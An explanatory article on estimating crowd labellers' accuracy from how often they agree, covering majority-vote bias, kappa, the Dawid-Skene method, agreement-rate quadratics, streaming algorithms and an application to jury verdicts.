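# Estimating Crowd Workers' Labelling Accuracy from How Often They Agree, Without Ground Truth

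## What does it mean to measure a labeller's accuracy without the right answers?

Crowd labelling means paying many people, usually over the internet, to label data, such as by marking whether a photograph shows a cat or which sense of a word fits a sentence. Researchers and companies use the labels mainly to train and test machine-learning systems. Because workers differ in skill and care, a buyer commonly collects several labels for each item and then has to decide which workers to believe. It would help to know each worker's accuracy, which is the share of their answers that are right, but the buyer doesn't have the right answers to check against. If workers make their mistakes independently, the buyer can estimate their accuracy using only the rate at which they agree with one another.

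Amazon Mechanical Turk was a well-known marketplace for such work until Amazon closed it on 30 September 2026. Kauffman, one of its workers, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that it opened in late 2005 and once had more than 500,000 workers. About 49,000 Mechanical Turk workers from 167 countries labelled ImageNet, a large collection of photographs for training image-recognition systems, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

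In *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010) used 200 photographs of birds, half showing Indigo Buntings and half Blue Grosbeaks. They gave Mechanical Turk workers a description and sample pictures of both species, then asked whether each photograph contained at least one Indigo Bunting. Forty workers answered for every photograph, giving 8,000 yes/no answers. The researchers could mark these answers because they knew which species each photograph showed. A buyer with new, unidentified photographs would have no correct answers to mark against.

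Accuracy matters to that buyer first because it changes which label wins. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2013), in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*, give the example of five workers labelling an item. Three answer "yes" and are each right 60% of the time, while two answer "no" and are each right 90% of the time. A majority vote returns "yes", but the best weight for a vote is the logarithm of the worker's odds of being right, which is 0.41 for each "yes" voter and 2.20 for each "no" voter. With these weights, "no" wins by 4.39 to 1.22, and if both answers were equally likely beforehand, "no" has a 96% chance of being correct.

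Buyers also use accuracy estimates to bar poor workers from further jobs or to pay them less. Joglekar and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that spammers, who answer without attempting the task, do a lot of bad work to maximise their income. But a buyer who dismisses good workers by mistake can get a bad reputation in the marketplace, and other good workers may then stay away.

### Gold labels and their limits

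The direct way to measure a worker's accuracy is to include items whose correct labels, called gold labels, the buyer already knows. Appen, a data-labelling company, calls these items test questions. Contributors answer them in a quiz before the job and again while they work, and the system automatically removes anyone whose accuracy falls below a set level. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the builders of ImageNet also mixed in images with known answers when they hired workers to check the boxes that other workers had drawn around objects.

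An expert often has to produce the gold labels, and an expert's time costs more than the crowd's. Each gold question also uses up an answer that could have gone to a new item. Liu, Ihler and Steyvers (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, study this trade-off for quantities such as prices. More gold questions give a better measure of the workers but leave less of their effort for the items the buyer cares about. Measuring one worker precisely takes many questions. If a worker gets 80 of 100 gold questions right, the 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from about 72% to 88%. With 20 right out of 25, the interval is twice as wide.

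The right answers are sometimes impractical to obtain. In *Learning From Crowds* (2010), Raykar, Yu and colleagues worked on software that judges whether a suspicious region in a medical image is cancerous. Only a biopsy can confirm this, and even a biopsy is sometimes inconclusive. Biopsies are also expensive, invasive and potentially dangerous, so developers often rely on the opinions of several radiologists instead.

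In that case a right answer exists, even though nobody has it, but some questions may have no right answer at all. One of the datasets that Joglekar and colleagues used included the question "Is the image beautiful?", and they treated the majority's answer as correct. Accuracy, as the term is used here, requires that a right answer exist, even if it is unknown, and no calculation on the labels can supply one.

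### Why not mark workers against the majority?

A buyer without gold labels might treat the majority's answer as correct and count how often each worker matches it. This method is simple but biased, because each worker's own vote counts toward the majority.

Suppose three workers are each right 70% of the time and err independently. A worker disagrees with the majority only when the other two agree on a different answer. This happens when the worker is right and both others are wrong, with probability 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063, or when the worker is wrong and both others are right, with probability 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147, for a total of 0.21. Each worker therefore agrees with the majority 79% of the time, which overstates their accuracy by nine percentage points.

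If three workers each have a true accuracy of p, the same calculation gives each an apparent accuracy of 1 − p(1 − p), which overstates p by (1 − p)². The overstatement is negligible for excellent workers but grows as they get worse, and three workers who label by flipping coins would each appear 75% accurate when their true accuracy is 50%.

Leaving out the worker's own vote does not fix the score. In the example, the other two workers agree on 58% of the items, and the third worker matches them on only 64% of those. The score is now too low because the other two sometimes agree on a wrong label.

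Scoring workers against the majority is even more misleading when their accuracies differ. Suppose one worker is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time. Against the majority of all three, the good worker scores 82% and the weak ones 76%. The real gap of 30 points shrinks to six, so a buyer who wanted to keep the best worker and replace the others would have little evidence of which one to keep. Raykar and colleagues point to the extreme case, in which several novices give an item the same wrong label and outvote the only expert.

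Labelling more items does not help. Joglekar and colleagues simulated groups of three workers in which each worker had an error rate of either 0.2 or 0.3. With 200 items, the majority-based estimate of a worker's error rate was off by 0.0638 on average. With 500 items it was off by 0.0625, which equals (1 − p)² at the average accuracy of p = 0.75. Hiring more workers per item does help, because each vote counts for less and the majority is more often right, but every extra worker has to be paid for every item. With five workers and 500 items, the average error in the same simulation was 0.0303.

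### Accuracy, reliability and agreement

A better estimate requires an explicit model of how workers make errors. The simplest in common use is the one-coin model, in which each worker has a single probability, p, of labelling an item correctly, whatever the item or its true label. The worker's error rate is 1 − p. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) explains that the name comes from imagining that the worker flips the same biased coin for each item to decide whether to answer correctly. If the true labels were known, estimating p would be a trivial matter of counting the worker's correct answers, as Gao and Zhou (2013) note in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*.

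For yes/no questions it is convenient to put accuracy on a scale whose zero is guessing. Reliability, written θ, is 2p − 1.

| Accuracy p | Reliability θ | Kind of worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | never wrong |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | good |
| 0.70 | 0.4 | mediocre |
| 0.50 | 0.0 | coin-flipper |
| 0.30 | −0.4 | wrong more often than right |
| 0.00 | −1.0 | always wrong |

A worker at the bottom of the table is as informative as one at the top, provided that the buyer knows to reverse the answers. The worker in the middle, with θ = 0, gives labels that carry no information about the truth. This literature calls such a worker a spammer.

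Two more quantities describe pairs of workers, and the buyer can compute both from the labels alone. The agreement rate, q, is the probability that two workers give the same label to the same item. Some papers call it the matching probability. The pair correlation, C = 2q − 1, rescales the agreement rate so that two independent coin-flippers, who match half the time, score 0 and two workers who always match score 1.

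The assumption of independent errors links the observable quantities to the hidden ones. Under this assumption, given an item's true label, one worker's mistake on it does not change the probability that another worker also gets it wrong. The workers' labels are still correlated, but only because both depend on the true label. Suppose that half of the photographs show buntings and that two workers are each right 90% of the time. If one says yes to a photograph, the other will say yes to it with probability 0.82, up from 0.5 for a photograph picked at random. But among the photographs that do show a bunting, the second worker says yes with probability 0.9, whatever the first one said.

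Agreement carries information about accuracy because accurate workers' answers have a common cause, the truth. The more often workers are right, the more often they agree. Two workers who are each right 90% of the time match on 82% of items. At 70% accuracy they match on 58%, and workers who guess at random match on 50%. If only the truth makes workers agree more often than chance, the amount by which their agreement exceeds chance measures how accurate they are.

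The condition is strong, and practitioners know it is not strictly true. Raykar and colleagues note that almost all radiologists give the same label to an advanced cancer because it is easy to see. Joglekar and colleagues found in their own data that workers' errors were positively correlated, since everybody erred more on the hard items.

### Agreement is not yet accuracy

Measures of agreement are much older than crowd labelling, and the best known is Cohen's kappa, from 1960. It corrects the raw agreement rate for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

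κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance term is calculated from how often each of the two people uses each label, and the formula doesn't use the true labels. Kappa measures how consistent two people are with each other, which statisticians often call inter-rater reliability. This differs from the reliability θ defined above, which compares one person with the truth.

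Kappa can vary widely even when the workers' accuracy stays the same. Two independent workers who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of the photographs. When half of the photographs show buntings, each worker says yes half the time, chance agreement is 0.5, and kappa is 0.64. When 95% of the photographs show buntings, each worker says yes to 86% of them, chance agreement rises to 0.76, and kappa falls to 0.25. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) makes the same point with an even lower kappa, −0.053, but gets that figure by entering the workers' accuracy, 0.9, where the formula calls for their agreement rate, 0.82. Its conclusion that high chance-corrected agreement is not necessary for good labels still holds after this error is corrected.

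Agreement is not sufficient for accuracy either. Passonneau and Carpenter observe that two workers who always answer yes/no questions wrongly agree every time. The workers' chance-corrected agreement is also perfect.

The pair correlation C is also an index of this kind. It equals kappa with chance agreement fixed at one half, and like kappa, it does not measure correctness on its own. It becomes evidence about accuracy only if we also assume that each worker has a single accuracy and that workers make errors independently. Even then, we have to rule out a mostly wrong crowd, because it can agree just as often as a mostly right one.

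### The likelihood method of Dawid and Skene

The standard solution comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, which dealt with errors in patients' records, where the "true" response is not available. Their model is more general than the one-coin model because it gives each observer a separate set of error rates for each true answer, but it still assumes independent errors. Counting each worker's errors requires the true labels, and working out the probable labels requires the error rates, so Dawid and Skene start from a guess and alternate between the two. In the version described by McCluskey, Enshaei and Hasan (2021), in *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers*, the first guess at the labels is usually the majority vote. The procedure marks every worker against the guessed labels, uses the resulting error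 rates to compute a new probability for each possible label of each item, then marks the workers against those probabilities, and repeats until the numbers stop changing. Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable as before, though the procedure can stop at a local optimum. Dawid and Skene called it "slow but sure". *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes the model as a workhorse of the field, and *AGORA* (2026), on combining ratings from language models that act as judges, still uses it as a standard of comparison. Methods based on agreement rates don't need guessed labels. They use only the counts of how often pairs of workers match, and under the one-coin model one can calculate accuracy from those counts by solving a quadratic equation.

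## How does the agreement rate of random pairs give the crowd's average accuracy?

Liu and Chen (2017), in *Sequential Peer Prediction*, study a buyer who must choose how large a bonus to offer for yes/no labels. A larger bonus costs more, but it persuades workers to try harder, which makes their labels more accurate. To find the best bonus, the buyer needs to know how accurate the labels are at each bonus level, but can't see the workers' effort or the right answers. Liu and Chen instead give each item to a new, randomly chosen pair of workers and count how often the two labels match.

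In the model, workers have one accuracy when they make an effort and a lower one when they don't. The cost of effort varies at random from worker to worker and from item to item, so at a given bonus only some workers make the effort. Suppose 60% do and are right 90% of the time, while the other 40% are right 65% of the time. A randomly chosen worker is then right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.8. This average is the accuracy, p, that the buyer wants to estimate.

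### The matching equation and its two roots

Two workers can give the same answer to a yes/no question in two ways. Either both are right, which happens with probability p × p if they err independently, or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). Two wrong workers always match, because there is only one wrong answer to give. The agreement rate is the sum of the two probabilities:

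q = p² + (1 − p)²

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives q = 2p² − 2p + 1. If we double both sides and subtract 1, the right-hand side becomes 4p² − 4p + 1, which is a perfect square:

2q − 1 = (2p − 1)²

The left-hand side is the pair correlation, C, and 2p − 1 is the reliability, θ, so the equation is simply C = θ². Taking square roots and solving for p gives

p = 1/2 ± √(2q − 1)/2

Suppose pairs of workers match on 68% of items. Then 2q − 1 is 0.36, its square root is 0.6, and the accuracy p is either 0.8 or 0.2. Workers with 80% accuracy are both right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%, and for workers with 20% accuracy these figures are reversed. The buyer sees only that 68% of items match, so can't tell which accuracy is correct from the match rate alone.

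Liu and Chen keep the larger root because they assume that workers are right at least half the time, even when they make no effort. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification*, also have to assume an average error rate below one half. Nobody can confirm this assumption from the labels, but it is usually mild because anyone can reach 50% by flipping a coin. A crowd does worse only if something misleads most of its members, such as instructions that swap the names of two bird species.

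| Agreement rate q | Pair correlation C | Accuracy, larger root | Accuracy, smaller root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.571 | 0.429 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.724 | 0.276 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.816 | 0.184 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.887 | 0.113 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.947 | 0.053 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Between the two ends of the table, the larger root is always higher than the agreement rate. A buyer who mistook the agreement rate for accuracy would therefore underrate a mostly right crowd, by as much as 12.5 percentage points when the true accuracy is 75%. The estimate also rises fastest just above q = 0.5. Going from 50% to 51% agreement raises it by seven points, while going from 90% to 100% raises it by only five. A small error in measuring agreement therefore distorts the estimate much more when the crowd is weak.

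A buyer who collects three labels per item can calculate the agreement rate just from r, the share of items on which all three workers agree. Each of these items has three matching pairs out of three. The rest split two to one, which gives one matching pair out of three, so the overall agreement rate is (1 + 2r)/3. If workers are unanimous on 52% of items, the agreement rate is 0.68 and the accuracy is 0.8.

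An observed agreement rate below 0.5 makes 2q − 1 negative, so the equation has no real solution. Two independent workers with the same accuracy match at least half the time in the long run, whatever that accuracy is, but a lower observed rate may simply be due to chance. Workers who are right 60% of the time should match on 52% of items, yet a sample of 100 pairs will contain fewer than 50 matches about three times in ten. Liu and Chen's procedure resets any rate below 0.5 to 0.5, which makes the estimated accuracy 0.5. It then raises the estimate to the accuracy of a worker who makes no effort, assuming the buyer knows this figure or a lower limit for it.

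Resetting is a sensible way to handle noise, but if the shortfall persisted over thousands of pairs, it would hide the fact that the model is wrong, perhaps because some workers are mostly right and others mostly wrong. A worker with 90% accuracy and one with 30% accuracy match on only 34% of items. If every worker labels every item, though, there is a limit to how low the average over all pairs can go. Even when forty workers split 20 to 20 on a photograph, 380 of the 780 pairs match, or 48.7%.

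### When one answer is more common than the other

The share of items whose true answer is "yes" doesn't affect the agreement rate, so the derivation doesn't need it. Under the one-coin model, two workers are both right with probability p² and both wrong with probability (1 − p)², whichever answer is true.

Suppose workers are right 80% of the time and 5% of the photographs show a bunting. Two workers will both say yes to 7% of the photographs and both say no to 61%, so they will agree on 68%. If half of the photographs showed buntings, the workers would both say yes to 34% and both say no to 34%, so they would again agree on 68%. But Cohen's kappa would be 0.10 in the first case and 0.36 in the second.

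Bonald and Combes's formula for the agreement rate holds even if the two answers are not equally common, although they assume equal shares. Liu and Chen allow unequal shares in their proofs. The result does require workers to be equally accurate on both kinds of item. If they recognise buntings more reliably than grosbeaks, the agreement rate depends on how many of each there are.

### Crowds of mixed ability

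So far every worker has had the same accuracy. If workers differ in accuracy, workers i and j match with probability pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ). Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives θᵢθⱼ, so the pair correlation of any two workers is the product of their reliabilities. For randomly chosen pairs, 2q − 1 is the average of these products.

It would be convenient if the average product equalled the square of the average reliability, because the buyer could then use the same equation as before. It falls slightly short, because a pair always consists of two different people. When the first worker drawn is the best in the crowd, the second comes from a slightly weaker remainder, and when the first is the worst, the second comes from a slightly stronger one. For n workers with mean reliability m, the exact relation is

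2q − 1 = m² − V/(n − 1)

where V is the variance of the reliabilities, meaning the average squared distance from m. To derive it, add up the products θᵢθⱼ over every ordered pair, including each worker paired with themselves. The total is (nm)². The self-pairs account for n(m² + V) of this, and no buyer can observe them. Subtracting them and dividing by the n(n − 1) pairs that remain gives the formula.

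Four workers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 have reliabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.05. The formula gives 2q − 1 = 0.25 − 0.05/3 = 0.233. Its square root is 0.483, so the estimated accuracy is 0.742, slightly below the true mean of 0.75. With forty workers, ten at each of these levels, the estimate rises to 0.749.

*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018), a paper on payments for honest reports, proves that the gap between the product of two workers' accuracies and the square of the average accuracy shrinks to zero as the crowd grows. When the pair comes from the N − 1 peers of a given worker, the gap is at most 2/(N − 2). This bound is loose, because the actual gap is the variance of the accuracies divided by N − 2, and the variance of values between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1/4.

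The gap matters most in a small crowd where one or two workers are much more accurate than the rest. If one worker is perfect and nine others guess, the mean accuracy is 55%. But every pair contains at least one guesser, so every pair agrees half the time and the estimate is 50%.

The buyer can't add the missing term back, because calculating V requires the individual accuracies. Liu and Chen avoid the problem for large crowds by making a "mean field" assumption. They assume that leaving out any one worker does not change the average accuracy, and argue that this is not unreasonable because the pool of candidate workers is generally large. Bonald and Combes keep the exact expression for a finite crowd, which makes the calculation more complicated.

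Workers also differ in how many labels they supply. If the buyer pools all the pairs of labels from a job, busy workers appear in more of the pairs, so the equation estimates the average accuracy of the labels rather than of the workers. Suppose half of a large crowd is right 90% of the time and the other half 60%, but the better workers supply three quarters of the labels. The average worker is right 75% of the time, while the estimate will be close to 82.5%. The estimate is more useful to a buyer who wants to know how good the dataset is.

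### Grading a classifier with fallible experts

Lehner (2015), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Automated Classification Systems Using Only Expert Ratings*, estimates how accurate experts are from how often they agree, then takes their errors into account when grading a program that sorts items into categories. Developers usually test such a program by comparing its answers with those of experts, which counts an error against the program whenever it is right and the experts are wrong.

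His equation allows for N categories. Two wrong experts no longer match automatically, because they may choose different wrong categories. If all the wrong categories are equally likely, two wrong experts match with probability 1/(N − 1), and the agreement rate is

q = p² + (1 − p)²/(N − 1)

With two categories, this equation is the same as Liu and Chen's. In Lehner's worked example, four experts each sort ten cases into four categories, giving 60 pairs of ratings, of which 20 match. Setting q to 1/3 and N to 4 gives an accuracy of 0.5. The smaller root is zero, because experts who always chose at random among the three wrong categories would also match a third of the time. Kappa for the same ratings, with chance agreement set at one quarter, is only 0.11, and by the usual standards a tester would reject these experts as a source of correct answers.

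Lehner keeps them. He first estimates the probable share of each category among the cases by taking how often the experts chose it and correcting for their estimated error rate. He then uses Bayes' rule to combine the ratings on each case. For example, where the four experts answered C, D, C and C, category C has an 86% chance of being correct. Finally, he groups the cases by how probable their most likely category is, counts how often the program chose that category, and adjusts for the chance that the category is wrong. The program's estimated accuracy is 0.731, well above that of the experts. There are only ten cases, so this figure only illustrates the steps. In most groups the adjustment gives an impossible value, above 1 or below 0, which Lehner replaces with 1 or 0.

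In simulations with five categories and three experts who were each right 60% of the time, the method's estimates clustered tightly around the program's true accuracy when the experts rated 5,000 cases, even when that accuracy was 90%. With 200 cases, the estimates stayed within ten percentage points of it. With 50 cases and experts who were right only 40% of the time, the estimates bore little relation to the true accuracy.

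Lehner also tested his method when its assumptions were false, by making some experts more accurate than others, some cases harder and some mistakes more likely. The method then estimated the experts' accuracy at 0.64 on average, when the true figure was 0.60, and underrated the most accurate programs. Most of these changes raise agreement without raising accuracy, but inequality among the experts slightly lowers agreement, as the formula for mixed crowds predicts. Three experts with accuracies of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 agree as often as three equal experts with an accuracy of 0.583. In a simulation with such experts, Lehner's method estimated a program's accuracy at about 92% when it was 90%. When he varied the difficulty of the cases by the same amount instead, the estimate was about 86%.

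He advises against using the method on forecasts. Doctors making a diagnosis are responding to a disease the patient already has, so their agreement can reflect the truth. But they can't respond to an outcome that hasn't happened yet, and two doctors may agree on a prognosis simply because they reason from the same signs.

### Judges and juries

*Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) shows that the same quadratic equation can be used to estimate how often juries reach the correct verdict. Courts rarely learn whether a verdict was right, but two American studies asked trial judges how they would have decided the cases their juries heard. Kalven and Zeisel's study from the 1950s covered more than 3,500 trials, and a National Center for State Courts study covered 290 trials in 2000 and 2001. Excluding hung juries, judge and jury agreed in 80% of the cases in the older study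 and 77% in the newer one.

Spencer treats the judge and jury as two fallible raters instead of taking the judge's verdict as the standard of correctness. If they are equally accurate and err independently, the larger root gives a jury accuracy of 89% for the older cases and 87% for the newer ones. The smaller roots are 11% and 13%. Spencer takes the larger root knowing that it may overstate accuracy, and he calls the possible overstatement "identification error". The calculation works whether a correct verdict means the one that the law requires on the evidence presented or the one that an observer with perfect information would reach.

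Spencer expects the true figures to be lower because judge and jury hear the same evidence, and misleading evidence may lead both to the same wrong verdict. If such shared influences added 6.5 percentage points to the agreement rate in the newer study, the jury's estimated accuracy would drop from 87% to 82%. He also fitted a more detailed model that used judges' and jurors' ratings of the strength of the evidence. Its estimates of jury accuracy were 83% to 85%, with standard errors of three to four points. In his preferred version of that model, juries convicted 25% of the defendants who were truly not guilty and acquitted 14% of those who were guilty, so they seem to be less accurate when the defendant is not guilty. The 290 trials came from four areas that the researchers did not pick at random, and Spencer warns against applying the results to other courts.

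He also thinks judges are probably somewhat more accurate than juries. If the judge is ten points better, the newer study's agreement rate implies that the jury is right 82% of the time and the judge 92%. The average is still 87%, because the correction for a mixed crowd is small even for a crowd of two. One agreement rate therefore gives a fairly good estimate of the average accuracy of a judge and a jury, but it cannot show how accurate each one is.

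## How is each worker's own accuracy recovered?

To tell good workers from bad ones, the buyer has to keep a separate count of matches for each worker. Take again the crew of four with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and suppose that all of them label every item. If they err independently, their labels will match at these rates in the long run:

| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Worker 4 | Random partner |
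|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 (accuracy 0.9) | – | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.660 |
| Worker 2 (accuracy 0.8) | 0.74 | – | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.640 |
| Worker 3 (accuracy 0.7) | 0.66 | 0.62 | – | 0.54 | 0.607 |
| Worker 4 (accuracy 0.6) | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 | – | 0.560 |

The last column gives qᵢ, the rate at which worker i agrees with a partner picked at random from the other three. Better workers have higher rates, but the rates are far from the accuracies. Worker 1 is right on 90% of items but matches a random partner on only 66%, because the partner is often wrong. To get from 66% to 90%, the buyer has to allow for the partners' mistakes without knowing how accurate the partners are. Some methods do this with the last column alone, while others need the rest of the table, which shows who agreed with whom.

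### A shortcut for large crowds

Liu and Chen need individual accuracies for a version of their bonus problem in which workers don't always respond rationally to money. Each worker may then have a different accuracy at each bonus level. The buyer compares a worker's labels with those of a randomly chosen peer, called the reference worker, and counts the matches.

Let p̄ be the average accuracy of the possible reference workers. A worker with accuracy pᵢ matches the reference worker when both are right or both are wrong, so

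qᵢ = pᵢp̄ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − p̄)

If the buyer knew p̄, this would be the equation of a straight line, and rearranging it would give the worker's accuracy:

pᵢ = (qᵢ + p̄ − 1)/(2p̄ − 1)

Strictly, p̄ differs from worker to worker, because nobody serves as their own reference worker. The buyer would therefore have to solve a system of quadratic equations in which each worker's accuracy depends on everybody else's. Liu and Chen found it hard to tell whether such a system has a unique solution, and solving a noisy version of it at every bonus level would take a lot of computation. Their mean-field assumption avoids both problems by using the same p̄ for every worker. The buyer averages the qᵢ, solves the matching equation for p̄, and puts it into the formula above.

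For the crew of four, p̄ is again 0.742, and the formula gives accuracies of about 0.83, 0.79, 0.72 and 0.62. It ranks the workers correctly but shrinks the gap between the best and worst from 30 percentage points to 21.

The estimates are too close together because some workers had more accurate partners than others. Partner accuracy averages 0.7 for worker 1 and 0.8 for worker 4. The shortcut assumes 0.742 for both, so it underestimates worker 1's accuracy and overestimates worker 4's. In a crowd of forty, with ten workers at each accuracy level, every worker's partners have nearly the same average accuracy, and the estimates for the best and worst workers are 0.895 and 0.602.

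A buyer who only wants to rank workers can skip the formula and sort them by agreement rate, provided that the rest of the crowd is better than guessing. Any two workers match each other equally often, so only their matches with everyone else can separate them. Writing the difference between their rates in terms of reliabilities shows this exactly:

2(qᵢ − qⱼ) = (θᵢ − θⱼ)(sum of the other workers' reliabilities)/(n − 1)

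The more accurate worker has the higher agreement rate whenever that sum is positive. If the other workers guess at random, the sum is zero and the two workers have equal rates, no matter how much their accuracies differ.

The formula has the same weakness because it divides by 2p̄ − 1, which is close to zero when the crowd is barely better than guessing. Even for the crew of four, an error of one point in qᵢ moves the estimate of pᵢ by about two points. The formula also returns an accuracy above 1 when a worker's agreement rate exceeds p̄, the rate at which a perfect worker would match the crowd, so a buyer has to cap the estimates at 1.

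### The agreement-based algorithm

Bonald and Combes use the same agreement rates but solve the quadratic system that Liu and Chen avoided. They can solve it because the equations share a single unknown, the sum of all the workers' reliabilities.

Call this sum S. The reliabilities of worker i's partners add up to S − θᵢ, so their average is (S − θᵢ)/(n − 1). The pair correlation of two workers is the product of their reliabilities, which gives

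2qᵢ − 1 = θᵢ(S − θᵢ)/(n − 1)

or, after rearranging,

θᵢ² − Sθᵢ + (n − 1)(2qᵢ − 1) = 0

Bonald and Combes write the equation in terms of error rates, but it is the same equation. If the buyer knew S, each worker's quadratic could be solved separately:

θᵢ = S/2 − √(S²/4 − (n − 1)(2qᵢ − 1))

This is the smaller root. The two roots of each equation add up to S, so in the crew, where S is 2, the larger roots are 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8. No reliability can exceed 1, so the buyer can reject these larger roots. Bonald and Combes assume that S is greater than 2, so this crew is at the boundary of the cases they cover.

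The buyer doesn't know S but can find it by trying values until the four reliabilities from the formula add up to the value tried.

| Trial S | θ₁ | θ₂ | θ₃ | θ₄ | Sum of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.97 | 0.884 | 0.624 | 0.410 | 0.204 | 2.122 |
| 2.00 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 2.000 |
| 2.05 | 0.724 | 0.566 | 0.384 | 0.194 | 1.868 |
| 2.20 | 0.600 | 0.492 | 0.345 | 0.178 | 1.615 |

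The reliabilities add up to more than the trial value when it is 1.97, and to much less when it is 2.20. A computer can therefore keep halving the interval between a value too low and one too high until it reaches S = 2, where the sum is also 2. The reliabilities in that row are the true ones, so the method recovers all four accuracies exactly from the last column of the first table. Bonald and Combes prove that the search can find at most one such value.

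Agreement rates estimated from a finite sample are slightly wrong, and sometimes no value of S fits them. The algorithm then sets every worker's accuracy to one half. Bonald and Combes describe this as falling back on a simple majority vote. However, their weighting rule gives a worker with an accuracy of one half a weight of zero, so the program must explicitly count the votes equally.

### Processing labels as they arrive

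Bonald and Combes designed the agreement-based algorithm for labels that arrive in a stream. It stores only each worker's current agreement rate and a count of the items so far. When a new item comes in, the program updates the rates and can then discard the labels. The likelihood method of Dawid and Skene has to keep every label in memory, because each round goes back over all the items with new error rates.

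It doesn't even have to compare every pair of workers. Count each "yes" as +1 and each "no" as −1, and add up the labels for the item. The number of peers who agree with a given worker is then

(own label × total + number of labels − 2)/2

If yes counts as +1 and no as −1, three yes votes and one no vote total 2. Each worker who answered yes has (2 + 4 − 2)/2 = 2 peers who agree, and the one who answered no has (−2 + 4 − 2)/2 = 0. With 200 workers, the program makes 200 calculations per item instead of comparing 19,900 pairs. It also uses accuracies estimated from earlier items to weight the votes on each new one, so the buyer gets an answer for each item straight away.

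The saving depends on the assumption that every worker answers any given item with the same known probability, α. Two workers therefore both answer a share α² of the items, and the program divides its count of matches by that expected share. If α is 0.5, it expects them to share a quarter of the items. A worker who answers 60% of items would share 30% with each partner who answers half, so a true agreement rate of 0.66 would appear as 0.79, making the worker look much more accurate than they are. The buyer could correct this by storing a second number for each worker, the number of comparisons actually made. But the average would then give more weight to the worker's busiest partners, so the quadratic would no longer be exact if those partners were unusually good or bad.

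A worker's accuracy may also change over time. Bonald and Combes mention that people improve with practice on most tasks, but get worse at tasks that depend on current knowledge, such as judging the stock market, if they don't keep up to date. Their method therefore gives recent items more weight. Each new item contributes a fixed share, β, to the agreement rate, and the influence of older items fades. In a simulation, ten workers' error rates rose and fell between 0 and 50% over a cycle of about 630 items. The estimates followed these changes well with a β of 0.03, which puts half of the weight on roughly the last 23 items. They lagged too far behind with smaller values and fluctuated with larger ones. They were least stable when a worker was close to guessing.

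### Comparing three workers

The methods so far average over a worker's partners. A buyer who keeps the agreement rate of each pair of workers can find one worker's accuracy without averaging or searching.

Workers 1 and 2 match on 74% of items, so their pair correlation C₁₂ is 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48. That number alone can't show how good either of them is, because accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 produce it, but so do 0.98 and 0.75. A third worker settles the question. The pair correlations are

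C₁₂ = θ₁θ₂ = 0.48
C₁₃ = θ₁θ₃ = 0.32
C₂₃ = θ₂θ₃ = 0.24

Multiplying the first two gives θ₁²θ₂θ₃, and dividing by the last cancels everything except θ₁²:

θ₁² = C₁₂C₁₃/C₂₃ = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64

Worker 1's reliability is therefore 0.8 and their accuracy 0.9, provided they are right more often than wrong. The same steps give reliabilities of 0.6 for worker 2 and 0.4 for worker 3. In effect, the buyer uses the agreement between workers 2 and 3 to judge how good worker 1's partners are.

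Joglekar and colleagues derive this formula in terms of error rates and assume that every worker's error rate is below one half. If eᵢ is the error rate of worker i and qᵢⱼ is the agreement rate of workers i and j, their result is

e₁ = 1/2 − √((q₁₂ − 1/2)(q₁₃ − 1/2)/(2(q₂₃ − 1/2)))

For the crew this gives 0.1, the correct value. The instructions in their paper estimate q from the number of times two workers *disagree*, but the formula requires the rate at which they agree. With the crew's disagreement rates, the expression under the square root is negative.

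With a fourth worker, there are six pair correlations and four unknown reliabilities, and the buyer can calculate worker 1's reliability from workers 2 and 3, 2 and 4, or 3 and 4. All three calculations give 0.8 if the agreement rates are exact, but they give different answers when the rates come from real samples. Joglekar and colleagues thought it unclear how best to use all the equations.

Pooling workers allows the three-worker formula to be used on a larger crowd. To evaluate worker 1, the method divides the other workers into two groups with no members in common and treats each group as one "super-worker", whose answer is the group's majority vote. It then applies the formula to worker 1 and the two super-workers. The groups must not overlap, because a worker who voted in both would make the super-workers' errors depend on each other.

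Pooling workers helps when they are about equally good. The majority of three workers who are each right 80% of the time is right almost 90% of the time, and a more accurate partner gives a more precise estimate. But a group can be less accurate than its best member. In an example from Joglekar and colleagues, a worker with an error rate of 0.1 joins two workers with error rates of 0.4. The majority of the three is wrong 20.8% of the time, so the good worker alone would have been a better partner. A group of two is never more accurate than its better member. If a coin flip settles their disagreements, the pair's accuracy is the average of the two workers' accuracies. In the crew of four, a buyer evaluating worker 1 would do best to use workers 2 and 3 separately and leave out worker 4.

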